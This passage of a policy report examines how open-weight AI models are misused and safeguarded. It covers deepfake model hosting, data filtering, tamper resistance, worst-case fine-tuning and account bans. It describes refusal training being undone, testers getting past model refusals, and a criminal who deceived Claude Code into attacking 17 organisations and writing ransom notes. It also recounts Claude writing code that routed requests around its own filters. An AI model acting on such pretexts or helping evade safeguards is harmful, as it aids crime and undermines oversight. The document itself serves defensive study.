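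The 935 can't be compared directly with the 34,439 from before the ban to work out how many models the ban removed, because Wang and colleagues searched for ten words in each category, whereas Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag. Someone would have to repeat the earlier search on Civitai to find out how well the ban is working.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the specialised models produce more harmful images than the ordinary models they derive from. They ran 170 of the specialised models and had another AI model score the images for harm from 1 to 5. On requests that matched a model's specialism, the specialised models averaged 3.42 and the ordinary ones 3.07. Adding the trigger words that developers recommend raised the specialised models' score to 3.49. The difference is modest, so a host does little to prevent generic violent or sexual images if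 it deletes the specialised models but keeps the ordinary ones. Deleting models of particular people achieves more, because an ordinary model has usually not learned the face of someone with 10,000 followers.

The counts of language models have the same limits. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so the average is a poor guide to a typical model. 10a Labs came somewhat closer to measuring actual use by searching for published software that relies on models without safeguards. It found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful ends, and even an application advertised as a malware generator may never have been used to harm anyone.

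### The hosts' rules in late 2026

Wang and colleagues compared the rules of seven hosts, all of which prohibit or restrict models of real people. Civitai has the clearest rule because it explicitly bans them. CivArchive publishes no content rules and no removal procedure.

Hugging Face's rules are less clear about models of real people. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reported in July 2026 that the rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent and any nudity involving minors. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a broader rule from 2024 against content published without the consent of "the people represented", and thought that models of real people probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. The difficulty is that a model can make thousands of pictures of someone but isn't itself a picture. Hugging Face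 could resolve this by adding a sentence about models to its rules.

Hugging Face leaves most language models without safeguards on its site, but it does remove some. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* recounts that in October 2026 a security publication drew attention to a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face had taken down for breaking its content policy. Thousands of other modified models stayed up, so an uploader would struggle to predict which ones the company will remove.

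The most serious recent criticism concerns Spaces, web pages on Hugging Face where visitors can try a model without installing it. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, prompted nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces to make a woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did. It then published its own Space, which recorded requests but produced no images, and received 1,081 requests in a week. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that 73% of them were sexual, and that 6.7% of the sexual ones, or about 50 requests, targeted a minor. Only 3% of all the Spaces AI Forensics audited checked the images they produced.

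Nine Spaces are a small sample, and a few persistent users could account for many of the requests. But the case for acting is stronger here than for stored files. A Space runs online on a page that Hugging Face provides, so the company can filter requests and results, as the provider of a hosted model can. AI Forensics' lead researcher complained that the company leaves this filtering to each Space's developer. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that the findings prompted Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, to refer the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

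Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia's chips. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, but the US Justice Department is looking into its effect on competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. When Huang resigned in November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that the company would "keep fighting for open-source AI", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

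These promises don't determine what Hugging Face will remove. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site permissive. It also needs governments' permission to export those chips, so a government that wanted a model taken down could put more pressure on Nvidia than on Hugging Face. If the deal goes through, the US government might be able to influence the site more easily, though campaigners might find it harder to embarrass.

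### How far displacement goes

Critics correctly point out that removed files move to other sites. CivArchive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12% of those Wang and colleagues found there. If every large host refused a model, people could still share it by BitTorrent, as Mistral did when it released its own model.

But many of the files in this supposed refuge are on a large company's servers. CivArchive keeps its archived files mainly on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files. Hugging Face could remove a good part of the archive by dealing with a few hundred uploaders, without finding or persuading whoever runs CivArchive. The archivists would then have to find another company willing to store very large files, or pay for the storage themselves.

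Language models without safeguards have a similar bottleneck. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so a host could affect far more of the supply by acting against them than by pursuing more than a thousand makers. The effect would be limited, since one of the three is the account whose models stayed available after it was removed from Hugging Face. The largest account takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page, so there would be demand for a replacement if it were removed.

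The prospect of removal can also lead people to copy models in advance. In November, when Huang's position at Nvidia was in doubt, a blogger predicted that Hugging Face could shut down if he lost it. According to Qazinform, the blogger urged people to download their favourite models and recommended GLM-5.3 among others. The fear was probably exaggerated, and Delangue replied that the site wasn't going anywhere. But each rumour of this kind leads people to save more copies on private computers, where no host can delete them. A host that deletes a few clearly dangerous models under a published rule should prompt less copying than one whose decisions look arbitrary.

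### Lawful work and private rules

A broad ban also removes harmless models. Two of the deleted Civitai models that reappeared on Hugging Face reproduced Vladimir Putin, and someone might want them for satire. A ban on models of real people removes them along with the models of actresses. Civitai could have allowed satire of politicians, but its staff would then have had to judge thousands of individual cases, and the payment companies might not have accepted the result.

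Closing accounts can do even more collateral damage. One of the three large repackagers is a student who converts almost any model. He has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 lacked safeguards. If Hugging Face closed his account, it would delete about 70 ordinary models for every one it meant to remove. Deleting only the 364 would take the company longer but be much fairer.

Payment companies raise a further problem, because they can in effect set rules for the public without having to justify them. A legislature that banned these models would have to debate and publish the law, and people could challenge it in court. A card processor can make a site change its rules by threatening to end a contract, and the site's users have nobody to appeal to. The same threat would also work against lawful pornography, unpopular political views or a model that embarrassed a bank.

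Such pressure can still be legitimate in cases like Civitai's. Private companies may choose their customers, and the women in these models never agreed to appear in them. The objection is a better argument for asking intermediaries to adopt narrow rules, publish their reasons and hear appeals than for ending the pressure. A host could also suspend downloads during the notice period, so that uploaders would still have time to object but archivists couldn't copy everything.

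### Casual users

Removing harmful models helps most if many people use them only because they are convenient. There is little direct evidence of this, since the counts are of files rather than people, but several findings suggest it.

10a Labs compared the supply of language models without safeguards with the number of new applications using them. Applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began to accelerate in mid-2025, coinciding with improvements to Ollama, a program that fetches and runs a model with a single command. This was months before a new tool caused a surge in the models themselves. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Convenience therefore seems to matter more than the number of models available, although programming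 with AI also became easier in 2025, which may account for some of the increase. If Ollama dropped the most popular of these models from its catalogue, people could still get them, but many applications would stop working as written.

In most of the requests that AI Forensics collected, people uploaded a photograph and asked for what they wanted, without trying to get around any safeguard. Some of these people would presumably give up if they had to install software and find a disguised file through a separate index, though nobody has measured how many.

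Checks at upload also appear to work when a host takes them seriously. Civitai, which signed the child-safety principles, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic images of minors, although they found thousands for making such images of adult women. The problem hasn't gone away, since Wang and colleagues later classified 1,105 models across the eight sites they studied as advertising minors in sexual contexts, a category that isn't limited to realistic images.

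A better test would follow the same models before and after a ban. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues studied averaged about 430 downloads each on Civitai. If the copies on Hugging Face averaged only a few dozen over a similar period, that would suggest most casual users had given up, provided they hadn't found the models elsewhere.

Pressure on model hosts and payment companies does least to stop someone fixated on a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found instructions for making a model of someone's face in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs, so deleting every existing copy of such a model would barely delay the person. They would still need a capable image model to start from, and only its developer can decide what that model can do when it is first published.

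## Safeguards built into published weights

An open-weight developer can't vet or talk to everyone who will download its model, but it can decide what the model can do for them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate filters alongside their open models to check questions and answers, but users can leave them switched off. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an assessment of the available methods, UK AISI still considers filters useful against accidents and unskilled misuse. Stopping a determined person requires a safeguard in the weights themselves.

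### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. This second step, refusal training, teaches the model to withhold dangerous information but leaves that information in place, and further training can undo the refusals.

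*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed intact. The released version scored zero on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it declined to answer. After further training, the model beat human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would therefore have revealed almost nothing about the danger.

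People can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Companies often train a model further on their own documents, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this kind of harmless training weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests did not detect it.

A developer can instead try to remove the knowledge after pretraining (unlearning) or keep it out of the training data. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger unlearning methods, trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal activity, and this works well until someone trains the model again.

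### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy helped found to publish large models. The researchers wanted a model that had little knowledge of biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

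Their filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every document in the training data for words on a list, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the listed words and passed. In the second, a small language model read the rest and decided which to discard. This classifier had been trained on some 198,000 examples to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and it used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour.

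O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed either every document that matched the word list (about 8% of documents) or somewhat fewer.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and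 reading.

The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics. The filtering withstood 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred.

That is a large improvement, but the retraining still took only about 17 hours on two chips, or around $140 at the same rental price. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. The test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a shortage of data would stop anyone, and nobody has measured how good the text has to be.

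Filtering also does little if the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it could read the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the model much worse at using such material, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

This weakness is less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the right paper for a model could read it without the model. A novice might not know which paper to look for. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model ignorant of the field may also search poorly. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. The weakness also helps honest users, because a vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the papers it needs.

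O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, and found no convincing evidence that it improved on filtering alone. Some of the false documents even made filtered models score better on the test, perhaps by familiarising them with the vocabulary.

The results come from small models that were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained to hold a conversation or carry out long tasks. A larger model might infer more from the harmless biology that remains. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because rudeness and compliance don't require precise knowledge, whereas a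 laboratory technique appears in relatively few documents and is hard to guess.

### Viral sequences and biological models

Filtering training data is simpler for some biological models, which learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text. A sequence usually comes with a label that identifies the organism, so developers can filter by organism instead of judging whether a paragraph sounds dangerous. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

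*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests how well such an exclusion lasts in Evo 2. It trains the model on some of the missing viruses and checks whether the model also improves on others, whether it can predict the effects of mutations, and whether its internal activity reveals how virulent a virus is. These are better tests than whether the model can reproduce a known sequence, which a person can look up.

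*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the cost of undoing such a filter. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made models substantially worse at three tasks involving viruses, with a greater effect in larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing viral families restored the lost ability for under $80. That cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The models also had to see data from a particular viral family to become good at it. Data from related families wasn't enough, so a developer might be able to exclude only the families that contain the worst viruses.

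The most likely reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that the missing data are easy to get. Scientists publish viral sequences in open databases, already in the form a model needs, while useful text about building a weapon is scattered and takes an expert to recognise. Deepfakes are even harder to prevent by filtering. A developer could remove every photograph of a particular woman from its training data, but someone who has 20 pictures of her can add her face back in minutes. Before paying for a filter, a developer should ask how much material someone would need to reverse it, and who has that material.

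### Training against simulated attacks

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. They treat the problem as an optimisation against changes that someone might make later. If w stands for the model's weights and a(w) for the weights after a simulated attack a, training looks for the w that minimises

error on useful tasks(w) − λ × average error on harmful tasks(a(w)),

where the average runs over many simulated attacks. The second term has a minus sign because the developer wants the attacked model to do badly at harmful tasks. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

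The computer copies the model, attacks the copy by training it to be harmful for a few steps, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats the process with other attacks. This takes a lot of computation because each adjustment requires a small attack. The method protects mainly against attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and a real attacker can use a different kind of attack or train for longer. Casper and colleagues say that each existing method trains against only a narrow class of changes.

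According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that has held up under outside testing is a defence that withstands several hundred training steps. People who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually uses several examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. UK AISI says that people can easily undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples.

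Researchers have also tested these defences in such different ways that their claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. Until most defences have gone through this test or a similar one, a developer's statement that its model is "tamper-resistant" shouldn't count for much.

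### OpenAI's worst-case test

If people can undo most safeguards, a developer should find out how dangerous its model is without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers played the role of an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build an equivalent one from scratch. They used the company's best training methods.

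For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web, and to solve problems from specialist datasets, some of which a novice couldn't have assembled. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's hosted model o3.

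OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind this design. The first is whether an attacker could push the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second, which concerns marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High". The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach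 "High" in biology or hacking even after this training, and OpenAI published it.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. In five simulated networks, it never completed an attack without hints, and neither did o3. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same hostile training. The test could also have understated the risk, because the researchers had little data for some skills, used fairly simple tools, and didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI was also testing its own model and had reasons to want to release it. Outsiders can now repeat the test because the weights are public, but OpenAI has already made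 the release decision that the test was meant to inform.

A worst-case result also goes out of date. The weights stay the same, but people find better training methods and tools to use with them, so an attacker in 2027 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's researchers did. A developer could allow for this by requiring results well below its limit. Wallace and colleagues also recommend looking at absolute risk, because small increases in risk add up across releases.

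The study also found little sign that filtering helped. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Its hosted model o4-mini hadn't had its biology data halved, yet the two models did about equally well on biology after similar training to stop them refusing requests. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's measures may have been too mild, since a model can still learn a subject from half as much data.

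### Staged release and vetted users

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model on its own servers and watch what people try to do with it. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further, which would show the developer how people are likely to modify the weights after release. Casper and colleagues add that the developer would want to leave this training unrestricted during such a trial, so that malicious users would have little reason to disguise what they are doing. Malicious users who are willing to wait for the weights could still avoid notice.

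Vetting lets a developer give earlier access to people with a good reason for it. UK AISI calls this "know your customer", a term from banking, where institutions must check who their customers are. Z.ai used a version of this when it gave security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. Vetting works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because a single careless or dishonest person with a copy of the weights could spread them.

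Engineers have proposed arrangements between fully open and fully closed release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that outsiders could not run the whole model alone. But sending every request back and forth makes the model slower, and outsiders can often reconstruct a small missing part. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure chips, or publish it in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. None of these arrangements seems likely to matter soon for the most capable open models.

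### How the methods compare

UK AISI's researchers rate training-data filtering and full-access audits among the most important techniques, though they call their ratings best guesses. Filtering reduces the danger, and an audit shows whether it worked by letting testers alter the weights as an attacker would. The researchers also list the option of not publishing a high-risk model's weights.

Casper and colleagues identify 16 unsolved technical problems and group them by the stage at which a developer or researcher would face them.

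| Stage | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Does filtering work equally well for different kinds of harm? |
| Training methods | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information a user supplies? |
| Tests under tampering | 4 | Which modifications should a worst-case test include? |
| Staged release | 3 | Can outsiders reconstruct the part a developer holds back? |
| Tracing published models | 3 | Can a hidden mark survive ordinary modification? |

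Tracing could help investigators and hosts identify a model after an uploader has removed its name, though it doesn't prevent misuse. Researchers can hide a mark in a model's weights or compare two sets of weights to see whether one derives from the other. Compression and further training can destroy the marks. Comparing every model on Hugging Face with the others would take millions of comparisons, so checking new uploads against a short list of dangerous models seems more practical. UK AISI thinks the main barrier is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt such tools.

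Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove, without revealing its training data, that it left certain data out. Others could then check whether the developer had kept a promise to filter its data, but such proofs currently require far too much computation for large models.

### What developers did

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded open models from ten organisations in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, at lengths ranging from a sentence to a full section. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, releasing in stages or tracing copies. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot credit them for it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly finds no public sign that leading developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards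 removed.

The record for 2026 is mixed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, in effect a short staged release. A joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes, published on 23 July, found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed it once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking until then, averaged 11 steps. K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 exercises on a web browser's software, while the best models did so in about 20.

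TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights. Four days was too short for Moonshot to retrain such a large model. It could have delayed the release, though it could fairly point out that K3 was well behind the best hosted models. But a staged release is of limited use if the developer sets the final date before the tests begin and doesn't say what result would change it.

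DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. The testers easily got past these refusals, and AISI said safeguards did little to impede its tests of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek claims that a later model set a new best among open models on cybersecurity tasks. A high score appeals to security companies but also suggests that the model could help attackers, so a developer that reports one should also report what the model does for malicious users.

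Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a commentary that favours tougher action against Chinese developers, cites tests by the US government's CAISI in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference matters for casual misusers, who use models unmodified, but much less for anyone willing to download a modified version, because refusal is the easiest safeguard to remove.

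*K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on another family of open models, found that the larger models refused harmful requests well in conversation but less reliably when they could run programs and edit files, partly because they reacted to alarming words more than to what a task would achieve. K2-Horizon stopped malicious tasks from making useful progress about as well as DeepSeek's V4-Flash did, but scored seven points below Kimi K3. The developers conclude that a person should approve important actions and that nobody should leave the models to work unattended with broad permissions. This is good advice for a company that installs the model, but the developers can't enforce it. Their tests also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the model's defences, so the scores are probably optimistic.

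None of this matches what OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and the extra safety training Meta reported for Muse Spark Open were worthwhile, but outsiders can't learn from either what a skilled attacker could get from the published weights.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Biological weapons require specialised knowledge that most people never use. A developer can remove much of it and still have a model that writes good emails, programs and school biology lessons. Hacking is different because the dangerous skill is mostly ordinary programming. An attacker looking for a security flaw needs a model that can read code and find what its author overlooked, and so does a programmer who wants to fix the flaw. A developer that removed everything useful to attackers would ruin the product for the customers it most wants.

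OpenAI's test supports this. Training gpt-oss on hacking exercises hardly helped, and poor planning and clumsy use of tools held it back. Developers are working hard to fix these faults for commercial reasons, and a model that gets better at long programming jobs will probably get better at long attacks too. Filtering every hacking manual out of the training data would not prevent that improvement.

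The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models is also much worse for hacking. A model that lacks knowledge of biology needs someone to find the right paper for it. In a cyberattack, much of the information that matters is in the target's own code and its computers' responses, which the model receives as it works, so it can do a good deal of harm using that information.

Filtering might still remove some narrow items, such as collections of working attack code, which could slow the least skilled attackers. Casper and colleagues treat the wider question as unsolved. For now, a developer worried about hacking probably does more good by giving defenders early access than by editing its training data.

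### Why a developer would pay

Filtering costs little compared with training a model, but it is risky. The developer has to choose the filter before pretraining starts and may not discover a mistake until the end of a long training run, when the only complete fix is to start again. A filter strict enough to catch most dangerous text also removes harmless text, so biologists may prefer a rival's model. A worst-case test on OpenAI's scale could cost as much as the million-dollar attack it imitates, and its result could give the developer a reason not to publish the model.

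Much of the benefit of safeguarding an open model goes to people other than its developer. Filtering biology out of one model's training data also does little for the public if criminals can download an equally capable model without that filtering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, and that the work is also risky for researchers because any safeguard will fail against enough effort.

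A developer still has some selfish reasons to pay for durable safeguards. The strongest is that they may allow it to publish a model it would otherwise have to withhold. For instance, most of the safeguards Meta relied on to lower Muse Spark's risk rating work only on its own servers. A model that lacked knowledge of biological weapons, however, would still lack it when its weights were published. OpenAI's worst-case test similarly gave the company a defensible reason to release gpt-oss.

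Business customers could give developers another reason to filter training data. A hospital that trains a model on its own records doesn't want to disable the safeguards by accident. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, harmless further training quickly disabled circuit breaking but had no effect on the protection from filtering. A developer could advertise that, and a cautious buyer might pay for it. Companies that sell only hosted models can use the same filters as a second line of defence, so revenue from open models doesn't have to cover the full cost of the research.

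Public money can lower the cost further. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the dangerous documents they had removed. A government institute could maintain a similar filter in several languages and offer it to any developer, along with testers who have enough computing power to simulate attacks. The developer would still have to accept the offer before it began training.

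## Account bans, lawsuits and prosecutions of misusers

A developer has to choose its safeguards before it knows who will abuse the model. Bans, lawsuits and prosecutions come later and target particular people, so someone first has to notice the misuse and find out who is behind it.

Investigations into misuse of a hosted model often begin in the provider's logs. A program flags a suspicious request, or another company sends a tip, and an investigator checks what else the account has done and which other accounts resemble it. The provider closes the accounts and shares traces such as website names and internet addresses with other companies and sometimes the police. Occasionally a company also sues, or the police make an arrest. Several of these steps are impossible when misusers run a model on their own computers, because there are no provider logs to check or accounts to close.

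| Step | What it needs | With a model on the misuser's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, and someone or something that checks them | The developer has no logs |
| Investigation | Records that connect requests to a person | Investigators have to start from victims, websites or payments |
| Ban | An account to close | There is no account |
| Sharing of traces | Traces that other companies can recognise | The crime may leave traces, but the use of the model leaves few |
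| Civil suit | Someone with a legal claim, and a defendant the court can reach | Victims may have a claim, but the developer often doesn't |
| Arrest | Evidence of a crime, and police with power over the suspect | Still possible, with much of the evidence on the suspect's computer |

Someone who misuses a local model is hardest to detect while still preparing. A scammer can write a thousand messages in private, but has to send them through a service the victims use, and then collect the money. Investigators can start from those messages and payments, though they will learn less about how the scammer planned the crime than if the scammer had used a hosted model.

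### An extortionist and a scam compound

Anthropic found that the criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations in 2025 had given its coding agent, Claude Code, a file of standing instructions in which he falsely claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and helped him break in. It then used the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

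Professional security testers make many of the same requests as attackers, so a provider has to look at the whole pattern of an account's requests. Testers don't ask for ransom notes, so a request for one points to an attacker, but by then the attacker has already stolen the data.

Closing his accounts may have protected others after 17 victims, but it couldn't recover what he had stolen. Anthropic mentions no arrest and doesn't say whether he came back or moved to another model. The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone activist and several criminal groups using AI agents in much the same way. Free, downloadable attack programs now provide many of the tools these agents need.

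The second case is a fraud business. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to invent people for dating profiles, translate messages to victims and make images of forged passports and legal notices. Some courted their victims before suggesting an investment. Others posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes. Judging by the scammers' conversations, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

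The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, one of the messaging services the scammers used. WhatsApp could have noticed them even if they had written their messages with a local model. But OpenAI's logs also contained the network's internal records, including workers' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI concluded that people who carry out such scams can themselves be trafficking victims. Arresting the person sending the messages could therefore punish a captive and leave the owner free to recruit a replacement. Records like these might help the police distinguish captives from owners.

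OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, but it doesn't say whether they returned. It had already banned two other scam networks in Cambodia. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions one in October 2025, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions another in February 2026, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Nothing published connects the three networks, but three bans in ten months suggest that banning one network does little to discourage the others.

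Both companies report on themselves and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable it found and aren't typical. Outsiders can't count the misusers the companies missed, and both companies benefit from looking vigilant. The most believable parts of their reports are those that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's account of a ban that failed.

### How soon misusers return

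In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutes. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies.

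The operator returned within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were using ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models, which refused less. Before each update, they ran a test to check that no question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

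The ban delayed the operator by a few days and shifted the activity to other models. Anthropic's filter kept the most worrying questions away from Claude, but this benefits the public only if the other models are worse at answering them.

Some misusers prepare for bans. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news for rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program requested the material in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for images. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. That is three to four batches per account, so losing any one account would barely have mattered. Anthropic expected further attempts and built detectors for this operation's habits, which are harder to change than an email address.

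The effect of a ban depends on how long misusers work before the provider notices them and how long they then need to return. A misuser who works for t days before each ban and returns after r days is active for t/(t + r) of the time. Someone who works for 14 days and returns after three is active 82% of the time. Keeping that person out for 14 days would reduce this to 50%, while catching them after one day would reduce it to 25%, even if they returned after three. Recognising returning misusers early can therefore reduce their activity more than making it tedious to open a new account.

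Banning an account within a day is still too slow to stop some crimes. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company.

Propaganda takes time to work because a fake newspaper must first find readers. Anthropic banned an account behind about 70 fake news sites and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their political positions seemed to depend on who was paying. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the sites built a real audience. The ban may be only part of the reason, since Anthropic also says most such campaigns attract few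 real readers.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success for similar reasons. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to assess. Automated safeguards and human investigators had together identified the accounts. The 832 accounts could belong to far fewer people if many of those people worked like the fake-news producer.

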